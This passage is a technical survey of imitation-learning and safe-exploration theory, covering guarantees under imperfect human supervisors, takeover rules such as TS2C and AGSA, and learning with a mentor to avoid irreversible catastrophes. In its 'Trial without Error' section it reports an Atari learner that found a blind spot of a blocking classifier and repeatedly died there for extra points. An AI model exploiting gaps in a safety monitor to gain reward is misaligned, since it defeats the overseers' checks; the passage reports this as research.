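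The condition on the supervisor is harder to meet. In the table's best row, the supervisor has to react to an action that wastes a twentieth of a step. If they react only to actions that waste a whole step, $pT$ is 200 and the guarantee is vacuous. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also seem to respond to stalled progress, and a robot can stall without any single action crossing the threshold.

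Failures that the supervisor misses also increase the bound. If the supervisor overlooks a high-cost error at one step in 1,000, and each error has a cost of up to 100, the first term grows by $200\times0.001\times100=20$. The derivation also assumes that retraining doesn't change the learner's behaviour where the supervisor did not intervene. A neural network can easily violate this assumption, since corrections in one state affect its actions in similar states.

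Liu and colleagues turned the analysis into a method called AdapMen, which compares the learner's action with the expert's and adjusts the threshold during training. With one human expert in the driving simulator, it did better than HG-DAgger, which used more human actions and was only slightly better than cloning. However, AdapMen needs the expert's action at every step to decide who should be in control, so a person would have to keep steering even when the learner is driving, which is the problem HG-DAgger was meant to solve.

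### Consistent supervisors and the case for plain cloning

The classical bounds suggest that labels in the learner's states are worth a lot. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can often do just as well without them. They assume that the supervisor always takes the same action in the same state at a given step, and that the supervisor's policy is among $M$ policies that the learner could adopt. After cloning $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's total reward falls short of the supervisor's by at most

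$$\frac{8R\,\log(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With a million candidate policies, a reward of 1 for success and 95 per cent confidence, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the formula. If the reward can be up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$.

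The improvement comes from counting episodes that contain an error instead of counting wrong steps. Suppose a clone errs at 1 per cent of the steps in the supervisor's episodes, and each episode has 200 steps. About 87 per cent of episodes contain an error if the errors are independent, but as few as 1 per cent may if the errors are bunched in a few episodes. The classical proof multiplies the error rate by $T$ in both cases. Foster and colleagues directly bound the probability that an episode contains any disagreement. This probability is the same whether the supervisor or the clone is acting, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. Cloning with the usual logarithmic loss makes this probability shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

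They also prove that no method can do better in general. In one task with two states and two actions, every learner falls short by at least a constant times $T/n$, even if it can ask the supervisor for labels anywhere and each mistake reduces performance by at most 1. Labels in the states the learner visits can still help in some cases, such as when the policy has separate parameters for every step.

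If the supervisor's actions vary, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives a similar bound for a DAgger-style method, with one term for the teacher's variability and one for how hard it is to recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues' result compares the learner with the supervisor as they are, so if the supervisor fumbles one action in ten, the learner can match them by fumbling just as often.

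### Random slips

A trainer would usually prefer the learner to do what the supervisor meant to do. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study this harder goal. Their supervisor intends to follow a good policy $\pi_h$ but slips with probability $\eta$ at each step and then takes an action from another distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi_{\text{noisy}}(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_h(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

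The learner sees only the noisy actions, but its performance is compared with that of $\pi_h$.

With demonstrations alone, the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. For a supervisor whose intended policy is deterministic, noise multiplies the bound on the learner's shortfall by roughly $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. This holds even if the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly. If the supervisor labels the states that the learner visits, the corresponding factor doesn't depend on $T$, and the learner needn't know the noise. The table gives both factors for $T=200$, assuming that no single wrong action accounts for more than half of the slips in any state:

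| Slip rate | Chance of an episode without slips | Factor for demonstrations | Factor for labels in the learner's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 7.6 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 1 in 29,000 | 32,000 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.38 |

The differences in the third column result from those in the second. When the supervisor demonstrates the task, a slip affects both the recorded action and the states that follow. If slips can't be undone, the supervisor almost never reaches step 150 along the intended path, so the demonstrations contain little data on what to do there. When the learner acts and the supervisor only supplies labels, a slip spoils one label but doesn't change the states that follow. The learner can therefore reach step 150 on the intended path, collect several labels for similar states and use the most common one.

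The exponential factor is a worst case. If the supervisor recovers quickly from slips, many states late in the task will still be near the intended path, and cloning should need far fewer demonstrations.

The guarantee for unknown noise also requires the intended action to be more likely than any particular wrong one. If no wrong action accounts for more than a share $\rho$ of the slips, the condition is $\eta(1+\rho)<1$, or equivalently $1-\eta>\eta\rho$. A supervisor can slip more than half the time and still meet this condition if the slips are spread widely enough across different wrong actions.

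But the condition has to hold in every state, however rare. A supervisor who always tilts a left-leaning peg the wrong way violates it, because their error rate in those states is 100 per cent. The theory then gives no way to recover the right action. The bounds for clean supervisors still apply, but they treat the wrong tilt as part of the behaviour to copy.

For known noise, Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for every candidate policy:

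1. The learner runs an episode with a policy drawn according to the current weights.
2. The noisy supervisor labels every state in it.
3. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates how likely those labels would be if the supervisor intended to follow that candidate and slipped at the known rate.
4. Candidates that make the labels more likely gain weight, and the next episode begins.

The version for unknown noise always executes the action with the most weight, so the learner's own randomness can't take it off the path.

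Sriraman and colleagues tested practical versions of NAIL on small language models. In one task, a model had to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and write out the intermediate steps. At each step, the teacher model had a 0.2 probability of making its first error, and everything it wrote after that error was also wrong. Cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions with the teacher, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

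A student model also learned nothing from standard on-policy distillation, in which it writes text and the teacher scores it. Like NAIL, this method uses feedback on the student's own output, so such feedback was not enough by itself. NAIL's student always wrote its most probable answer, while the standard student sampled at random and could introduce errors.

For robots, the theory favours DAgger-style labels, but people find these awkward to give and may therefore get them wrong more often. A takeover falls between DAgger-style labels and a full demonstration. It starts in a state that the learner reached, but after that the supervisor's slips affect the states as well as the labels. If the supervisor slips at random on 10 per cent of steps, 12 per cent of 20-step takeovers contain no slip, compared with almost no 200-step demonstrations. This suggests that random slips harm takeovers much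 less than full demonstrations, but nobody has proved it for human gating.

### Supervisors who improve

People also get better with practice, so the early labels in a data set may be worse than the late ones. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2019) treats such a person as a sequence of supervisors $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots,\psi_N$, one for each round. The learner trains on the labels it gets at the time, but the paper measures its loss against the labels the last supervisor would have given.

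The loss in each round is the average squared distance between the learner's actions and the supervisor's. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. Balakrishna and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Reg}(\psi_N)\le \text{Reg}(\psi_1,\dots,\psi_N)+4D\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\,\|\psi_N(s)-\psi_i(s)\|$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions and the expectation is over the states that the learner visits in round $i$. The first term on the right is the ordinary regret, with each round's own labels. The sum is the price of the supervisor's early mistakes. If the supervisor settles down, so that the labels approach the final ones in every state, the sum grows more slowly than $N$. The average extra loss then goes to zero without anyone relabelling the old data.

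The bound can take many rounds to become useful. Suppose sideways actions range from −1 to 1, where 1 moves the system 10 millimetres, and the supervisor is off by 3 millimetres in the first round, 1.5 in the second, 1 in the third and so on. After 100 rounds, the average extra loss is at most 0.12. The loss is a squared distance, so this bound corresponds to an error of 3.5 millimetres, which is more than the supervisor's error in the first round. After 1,000 rounds, the bound corresponds to 1.3 millimetres. The theorem guarantees little to a team that trains for a few dozen rounds, and the team may do better to discard the first few rounds of labels.

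The proof compares the learner with the last supervisor, who may still be wrong. A supervisor who gradually settles on a spot three millimetres left of the hole fully meets the assumption. If the supervisor's habits keep changing, the assumption fails and the sum can grow as fast as $N$. The proof also assumes strongly convex losses and labels for every state the learner visits, so it doesn't cover HG-DAgger.

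A stronger version of the theorem compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's states. It also assumes that a small change in the policy changes the visited states only a little. Inserting a peg into a hole probably violates this assumption, because a fraction of a millimetre at the rim can determine whether the peg goes in or jams. The experiments used a planning program that improved as it gathered data, so they don't show how well the theorem describes people.

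### Supervisors the learner cannot copy

Sometimes no policy available to the learner matches the supervisor, for example because the supervisor perceives things that the learner can't. Researchers call this *misspecification*, and it keeps the first term of Li and Zhang's version of the DAgger bound above zero. If the best available policy disagrees with the supervisor at 2 per cent of steps, the bound on the extra cost never falls below $u\times200\times0.02=4u$, however many rounds the supervisor labels.

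A learner in this position should look for the best policy it can actually carry out, which may differ a lot from the supervisor's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower bound by Jia and colleagues to show how hard this can be. For an episode of $T$ steps and any number of candidate policies $M$ up to $2^T$, some tasks require on the order of $M$ queries, to the supervisor or to a simulator that gives the outcome of any action in any state, to find a policy within 1/4 of the best. With 20 steps, $M$ can be about a million.

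The result holds even though this supervisor gives more than labels. For any action in any state, the learner can find out the value of taking that action and then letting the supervisor take over. That value may be useless to a learner that can't do what the supervisor would do next. Suppose a person can free the peg from every kind of jam, but the robot can free it from only one. All the jams look equally harmless if the values assume that the person takes over, so the robot has to find the one it can handle by trial and error.

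The lower bound doesn't contradict the DAgger bound. The DAgger bound compares the learner with the supervisor and includes a penalty for their remaining disagreement, which may be large enough to make the bound useless. The lower bound concerns getting close to the best policy that the learner can carry out.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm called STILE that needs only a moderate number of demonstrations if it knows exactly which states every candidate policy would visit. A shortage of demonstrations is therefore not the obstacle either. But STILE has to compare every pair of policies, and a million policies make about 500 billion pairs.

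GUITAR, a practical method, learns a reward from the demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy. To make the search manageable, it starts practice episodes from states in the middle of the demonstrations. Its guarantee depends on how much improvement the learner misses because some actions are unavailable to it. If this missed improvement is small for every reward and policy under consideration, the gap between the learner and the supervisor grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$.

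The learner may be unable to reach some of the supervisor's states, and practice from those states is wasted. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore suggest adding starting states from other data, such as a less skilled robot's attempts, if those states cover the ones the learner's best policy would visit. By this reasoning, a mediocre demonstration that the robot can reproduce may be more useful than an expert one that it can't. Starting in the middle of a task is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone has to put the arm and the peg in position.

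### Guarantees by type of error

In the table, $T$ is the length of an episode, $M$ the number of candidate policies, $n$ the number of labeled episodes and $R$ the largest possible total reward. The other symbols are defined above, and the entries omit constants.

| Supervisor's error | What the proofs guarantee | Compared with | Cost in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, demonstrations only | Shortfall of $R\log M/n$ | The supervisor | All steps of $n$ demonstrations |
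| None, labels in the learner's states | Extra cost of $uT\epsilon$ | The supervisor | All steps, in every round |
| The same wrong action every time | The bounds above, which allow the learner to copy the error | The supervisor, error included | As above |
| Random slips, demonstrations only | A shortfall that shrinks with $n$, but with a factor of up to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ | The supervisor without the slips | Exponential in $T$ in the worst case |
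| Random slips, labels in the learner's states | Shortfall of $R\log M/n$, if the intended action is the likeliest in every state | The supervisor without the slips | All steps of $n$ episodes |
| Small mistakes left uncorrected | Extra cost of $pT+f\epsilon T^2$, if every larger mistake triggers a takeover | The supervisor | A share $f$ of steps |
| Early labels worse than late ones | An average extra loss that goes to zero | The best single policy in hindsight, judged by the last supervisor's labels | All steps, in enough rounds to outweigh the early labels |
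| Actions that the learner cannot reproduce | Nothing efficient without further assumptions | The best policy the learner can carry out | Up to about $M$ queries |

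## What can be proved about harm during training

The bounds for imitation apply to the policy that training produces, so a robot's final policy could satisfy them even if the robot broke a hundred jars during training. Limiting the breakages requires a separate guarantee about the mixed policy of learner and supervisor, which controls the robot until training ends.

Either guarantee can hold without the other. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), an unprotected learner violated the safety limits many times on two tasks, but the violations levelled off as it learned to avoid them, so its final policy was much safer than its training. With a filter, a program that replaces unsafe actions, there were no violations on the same tasks across five training runs. The paper proves that a filter need not lower the performance the learner eventually reaches, provided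 the filter keeps the system safe whatever the learner proposes and doesn't block too much. How long the learner takes to reach that performance is an open question.

Protecting the learner can also disrupt its learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), a safe controller took over often and abruptly, and the error in the learner's value estimates kept growing. The paper attributes this to the data jumping between the learner's actions and the controller's, which made the data hard for a neural network to fit.

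### Taking over when an action costs too much

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) study a learner whose supervisor may not be very good at the task. They call the supervisor a teacher, and in all their experiments it is a program with a fixed policy.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, but the cautious supervisor would stay behind. If the supervisor takes over whenever the two would act differently, the car never overtakes, and the learner never finds out what overtaking leads to. The researchers' method, TS2C (teacher-student shared control), compares values instead. The supervisor takes over only if

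$$V^{h}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[Q^{h}(s,a)\bigr]>\varepsilon$$

Here $V^{h}(s)$ is the value of the state if the supervisor acts from now on, and $Q^{h}(s,a)$ is the value if the learner takes action $a$ and the supervisor acts afterwards. The left side is the value lost by letting the learner act for one step.

Suppose following the slow vehicle earns 30 points. If the learner starts to pull out and the supervisor drives from there, the total might be 29.5. The loss of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1.2 that the researchers used for driving, so the learner keeps control. If there is a lorry in the next lane, the total might be 12, a loss of 18, and the supervisor takes over. The supervisor only needs to know that starting to overtake does no serious harm, not that overtaking is a good idea.

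Xue and colleagues prove a lower bound on the mixed policy's return $J$, which is its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}})\ge J(\pi_h)-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of steps under the supervisor's control, with later steps counting for less. The proof adds up the price of every step. When the supervisor acts, the price is zero. When the learner acts, it is at most $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the supervisor would have taken over. With discounting, all the steps together count as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. (The paper defines $\beta$ with an extra weight for how much the two policies differ, which the proof doesn't quite support. A version in the appendix leaves out the factor $1-\beta$ and is always safe to use.)

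The bound compares the mixed policy with the supervisor and sets no upper limit on performance, so a weak supervisor doesn't stop the learner from doing better. It is also loose, allowing a loss of 114 points when $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=1.2$ and the supervisor controls 5 per cent of steps. Reaching the destination earns a bonus of only 20 points.

For the rule that compares actions, the corresponding bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 instead of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound also limits how far the mixed policy can outperform the supervisor, but the factor is so large that this limit hardly constrains anything. The experiments are better evidence that comparing actions holds learners back. Xue and colleagues tested supervisors from three stages of training in a driving simulator. TS2C's learner reached about the same performance under all three within 200,000 steps,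 while two earlier methods did much worse with the weaker supervisors.

### The price of safety in crashes

To limit harm, TS2C deducts $\eta$ points of reward for each unit of training cost, such as a crash, and applies the same takeover rule to the combined reward. Putting this reward into the lower bound and rearranging gives

$$C(\pi_{\text{mix}})\le C(\pi_h)+\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)}+\frac{J(\pi_{\text{mix}})-J(\pi_h)}{\eta}$$

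where $C$ is the expected discounted cost. The three terms are the supervisor's own cost, the harm that the takeover rule tolerates, and an allowance for reward that the mixed policy earns beyond the supervisor's. If overtaking earns the car more reward, the bound permits more crashes in exchange.

Suppose the supervisor's cost is 0.5, the mixed policy earns 5 points more than the supervisor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are as before:

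| Deduction per crash, $\eta$ | Supervisor's cost | Tolerated harm | Allowance for extra reward | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The larger deduction also makes the supervisor stricter. It now takes over when one step by the learner would add 0.001 expected crashes, rather than 0.01, so the learner gets less practice in risky states. A trainer can let this threshold change over time. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), the threshold adapts to how safe recent training has been.

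However large the deduction, the bound still includes the harm the supervisor itself causes, and a bad supervisor can be worse than none. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested programs that take over to stop simulated robots from falling. On a two-legged walker, the weakest program led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training, and the learner failed to learn the task. The paper recommends measuring, before training begins, how many falls such a program prevents.

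### When the value estimate is wrong

The proofs assume that the supervisor's true value function is known. In practice, TS2C estimates it with ten neural networks, which are trained while the supervisor drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions.

An estimation error can make a harmful action look harmless. If every estimate can be off by 0.5, a step that seems to lose 1.2 points may really lose 2.2. The mixed policy can then lose 95 points over the whole run, on top of the 114. An error in the other direction causes a needless takeover, which doesn't make the mixed policy any worse than the supervisor but deprives the learner of practice.

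The dangerous errors are most likely in states that the supervisor seldom visits. A careful driver rarely skids, even with some noise in the steering, so the networks have little data on skids. TS2C also has the supervisor take over when the ten networks disagree strongly about the learner's action. But the networks all train on the same data, so they can all make the same error. The bounds don't cover the first 50,000 steps either, when the noise can cause a crash.

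Safe training with TS2C also guarantees little about how the learner behaves alone. Xue and colleagues bound the difference in total reward between the mixed policy and the learner's own policy, and this bound shrinks as takeovers become rarer. But if rewards are at most 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible total is 100, and the bound can reach that maximum when the supervisor controls only 0.5 per cent of steps.

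### A gate that learns from human judgement

TS2C needs a task reward, and it needs enough data on the supervisor's behaviour to estimate its values. Both are hard to get when the supervisor is a person. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, use human judgement instead. In their method, AGSA, a program called the gating agent decides when to hand control to the person:

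1. After each handover, the person says whether the situation called for one.
2. The person controls the system for a fixed number of steps, four in the standard setting.
3. The person says whether this stretch went better or worse than the one in the previous takeover.
4. These comparisons train a model of reward, and the gating agent learns whether the person or the learner should act in each state to earn more reward in the long run.

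The reward model is a standard one for comparisons. If it assigns two stretches the totals $R$ and $R'$, it predicts that the person prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{R}}{e^{R}+e^{R'}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, that is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions match the answers.

The learner trains on the same penalty for takeovers as in RLIF. It never trains on the person's actions, so it can't learn to copy a clumsy person, although that person can still leave it in an awkward position.

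Let $\varepsilon_r$ be the largest error of the reward model for any state and action. The mixed policy then satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}})\ge\max\{J(\pi_h),J(\pi)\}-\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

So apart from the error term, training goes at least as well as if the better of the two had acted alone. A poor supervisor can't drag it below the learner's own level. A bound on harm has the same form:

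$$C(\pi_{\text{mix}})\le\min\{C(\pi_h),C(\pi)\}+\frac{2\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest error when the model has to predict cost instead of reward. (The paper prints half this error term, but its own proof gives the version here.) For the final policy $\tilde\pi$, if it earns the highest possible intervention reward, the guarantee is

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge J(\pi_h)-\frac{4\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

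This last proof assumes that the final policy avoids every takeover, so it fails if no policy can.

The error terms are the guarantee's weak point. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. An error of 0.005 per step makes the first error term 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Some errors also can't be found from comparisons. For example, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step would change none of the predicted preferences, because all stretches have the same length.

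In most tasks, a single gate also can't make both bounds on the mixed policy tight, because the bound on return needs a model that predicts task reward and the bound on harm needs one that predicts cost. A person who prefers whichever stretch of driving got further down the road is training a model of task reward. The proofs also leave out the person's judgments of the handovers, which the actual method adds to the reward model.

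### People and programs as supervisors

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with human supervisors only in a driving simulator. The participants were college students with little or no experience with it, and the software added random delays and bursts of speed to make their job harder. In the experiments with simulated walking and running robots, the supervisors were programs. Their feedback was based on the true reward and an expert's value function, so it was probably more accurate than a person's would be.

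Each method in the table had 20,000 steps of training with the students. EnsembleDAgger requests help when several policies disagree. The human steps include time spent watching, and a violation is a collision or leaving the road:

| Method | Human steps | Violations in training | Success alone | Cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% | 8.4 |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% | 6.1 |
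| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% | 3.9 |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% | 5.8 |

AGSA had the fewest violations in training, but RLIF's learner had a lower cost per drive when driving alone. AGSA's learner earned about 55 per cent more reward per drive, so it probably drove further and had more chances to crash. AGSA's 51 violations in 20,000 training steps amount to about one every 390 steps. The method reduces harm during training, but a bound on total cost still allows quite a few accidents.

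### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some accidents are so serious that training should avoid them entirely. An early attempt to do this relied on human vigilance, with no proof that it would work. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers watched learners play three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe, such as being caught by the coyote in Road Runner. A classifier then learned to imitate their decisions and took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. It also worked at first in Road Runner, but after 16 million frames the learner found a place at the top of the screen where the classifier missed the danger. Dying there earned extra points, so the learner did it repeatedly. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their labels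 and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames. The amount of human labour was harder to reduce. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 contained an attempted catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 such examples, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. If the learner had already avoided most catastrophes, it would have attempted one in about 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

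Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when a learner can provably avoid catastrophe while needing less and less help. Their supervisor is a mentor, who helps only when asked. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these numbers. The learner's regret is the difference between the mentor's product and its own:

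$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(s_t,\pi_m(s_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi_m$ is the mentor's policy. The learner never sees $\mu_t$, because in real life one only finds out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The product makes the problem much stricter than the usual one. Usually the average loss per step has to approach zero, but to survive here, the learner needs its *total* risk to approach zero. Suppose a learner's average risk per step is $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. That risk falls from 1 per cent over 10,000 steps to 0.1 per cent over a million, which is an improvement by the usual standard. But the expected number of catastrophes, if each could be repaired, rises from 100 to 1,000.

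### Why similar states are not enough

The learner can't ask about everything, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: in state $s$, the action that the mentor would take in another state $s'$ is nearly as safe as the mentor's action for $s$ itself, if the two states are similar. In symbols, for some constant $L$,

$$\bigl|\mu_t\bigl(s,\pi_m(s)\bigr)-\mu_t\bigl(s,\pi_m(s')\bigr)\bigr|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

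If a doctor recommends a biopsy for a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, a biopsy is probably also a sound choice for a 3.1-millimetre spot.

This assumption doesn't suffice. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret of any learner approaches 1, which means the learner is almost certain not to survive even though the mentor is certain to.

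In the proof, states are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't infer which is safe from any other section. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 32,000 sections and $L=1$, the learner has to guess in at least 97 per cent of the sections. A wrong guess has at most a 1 in 64,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so local generalization holds. But the learner guesses wrong nearly half a million times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent.

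### Asking in unfamiliar states

The counterexample works only if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class that the learner knows. They measure how limited a class is in two standard ways.

The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than $c$ metres" have VC dimension 1 because, for example, with obstacles at 5 and 10 metres, no such rule brakes for the far one but not the near one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are *smooth*, meaning no small group of states is much more likely than under some fixed distribution.

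If an adversary can choose the states freely, the class must instead have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can keep choosing a distance in the middle of the range where $c$ might still lie.

Under either assumption, the learner can use a simple procedure:

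1. It keeps a weight for every candidate policy. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that this policy proposes.
2. It searches its memory for the most similar state in which the mentor chose the *same* action.
3. If even that state is further away than a threshold, the learner asks the mentor, carries out the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Occasionally it also asks at random, and reduces the weights of candidates that would have answered differently.

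A car that has observed its mentor braking in fog, but never accelerating, can therefore brake in fog on its own but must query the mentor before accelerating.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the threshold limits how much risk each one adds. If the threshold is $\rho$, a mistake adds at most $L\rho$ to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action in a state no further than $\rho$ away. With $L=1$, $\rho=0.001$ and 20 mistakes, the added risk is at most 2 per cent. For longer runs, the learner uses a smaller threshold from the start, so that its total regret approaches zero as $T$ grows. The number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, so the share of steps on which the learner asks a question approaches zero.

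How fast this happens depends on $n$, the number of dimensions that describe a state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, proves that the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For one dimension and a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions, compared with 100,000 for the earlier method, though the regret shrinks a little more slowly. Leaving out constants, the pattern is:

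| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, for $T$ = 1 million | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 7 | 42% | $10^{16}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

Seven numbers are just enough to describe the joint angles of a robot arm, with none left for the peg or the hole. At ten steps a second, $10^{16}$ steps would take about 30 million years. Plaut and colleagues concede that when $n$ is large, the bounds are barely better than asking at every step. Starting with recorded demonstrations could help, since the learner would not have to ask questions in every region.

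### What the mentor's own safety allows

Vanishing regret means that the learner becomes about as safe as its mentor, which may not be safe enough over many steps. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each step has a probability of only $0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx0.37$ of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. If the probability per step is 0.99999, the probability over 10,000 steps is about 0.90.

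At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. For a 90 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour day without harm, a mentor would need a risk of about 1 in 2.7 million per step.

With an unsafe mentor, vanishing regret can also be trivial to achieve. If the mentor's chance of survival approaches zero as the run gets longer, so does the most any learner can lose relative to the mentor. Even a learner that drives off a cliff then has vanishing regret. Plaut and colleagues point this out, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if they can't find a mentor who is almost always safe.

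The later paper partly avoids this problem by measuring regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products. A difference of 0.1 means the learner's chance of survival is about 90 per cent of the mentor's. If the mentor's chance is 0.37, the learner's is about 0.33. The proof for this version requires that no action is certain to cause catastrophe.

### Earning reward without a second chance

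A learner that only avoids catastrophe might never do anything useful, so in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues add a task reward. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar doors, one leading to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. The learner can't safely find out which is which by trying them, but it can by asking a mentor one question.

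Their definition of regret includes the later losses caused by a bad choice. The mentor and the learner each start from the same state and act for $T$ steps, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's. A learner that ends up in Hell has regret of nearly $T$. Some other theories would compare the learner with the best policy from its current state, so a learner in Hell would have no regret.

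Plaut and colleagues prove that the procedure for avoiding catastrophe works here without any change. The regret is at most

$$(T+1)\times(\text{total added risk})$$

This resembles the argument for cloning, in which the learner can lose all later reward after the first disagreement. The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the learner reaches, and it is no larger than the added risk. The second comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would. To bound this part, the proof defines catastrophe as straying from the states the mentor would reach. This works because the learner never observes $\mu_t$, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the definition, and the bound holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Each time the learner strays, it can lose at most the reward of the whole run.

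Since the total added risk approaches zero, the regret grows more slowly than $T$, and the average loss per step approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many states, irreversible mistakes and no resets.

Two of the assumptions are hard for a robot to meet. Local generalization now has to hold for movements as well, so if the learner uses the mentor's action from a similar state, it has to end up in similar places with similar probabilities. For a peg at the rim of its hole, $L$ would be huge. The learner also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, which nobody has for camera images. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a related experiment in which learners asked for help when they were uncertain. This mostly kept them from pursuing the wrong goal in new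 situations, but the paper also reports substantial weaknesses in current methods.

### A mentor who tires

Both theories assume a mentor with a fixed policy, who always gives the same answer in the same state. But people get tired, and the workload in the theory is heavy. At the 0.8 seconds per frame that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong, 32,000 answers take seven hours. Sessions in the AGSA experiments lasted at most half an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours after each one. On that schedule, seven hours of answers would take about 14 sessions over two days.

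A short lapse can account for most of the danger. Suppose a mentor's risk per step is 1 in 100,000 for 9,000 steps, then rises to 1 in 1,000 for the last 1,000 steps because the mentor is tired. Those last 1,000 steps contribute over 90 per cent of the total risk. The chance of survival is 0.34, compared with 0.90 if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100,000 throughout.

The learner carries out the mentor's answer immediately, so a wrong answer can cause a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the learner remembers the answer, treats that action as familiar in every similar state, and no longer asks before taking it. The weights will usually still favour the right action, because most of the mentor's answers support it, but when they don't, the learner can take the wrong one without asking. If one in 1,000 of the mentor's answers is wrong, 32,000 answers leave up to 32 wrong actions that the learner can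 take without asking in similar states.

The later paper's proof also requires that some candidate policy match all of the mentor's answers. No such policy exists if a human mentor gives two different answers in the same state.

One possible fix is to count an action as familiar only after the mentor has chosen it in several nearby states, much as repeated labels help with random slips in imitation. The learner would have to ask more questions, and neither paper analyses this version. It would also do little about tiredness, because a tired mentor may repeat the same mistake. Spreading the questions over different sessions or mentors would make this less likely.

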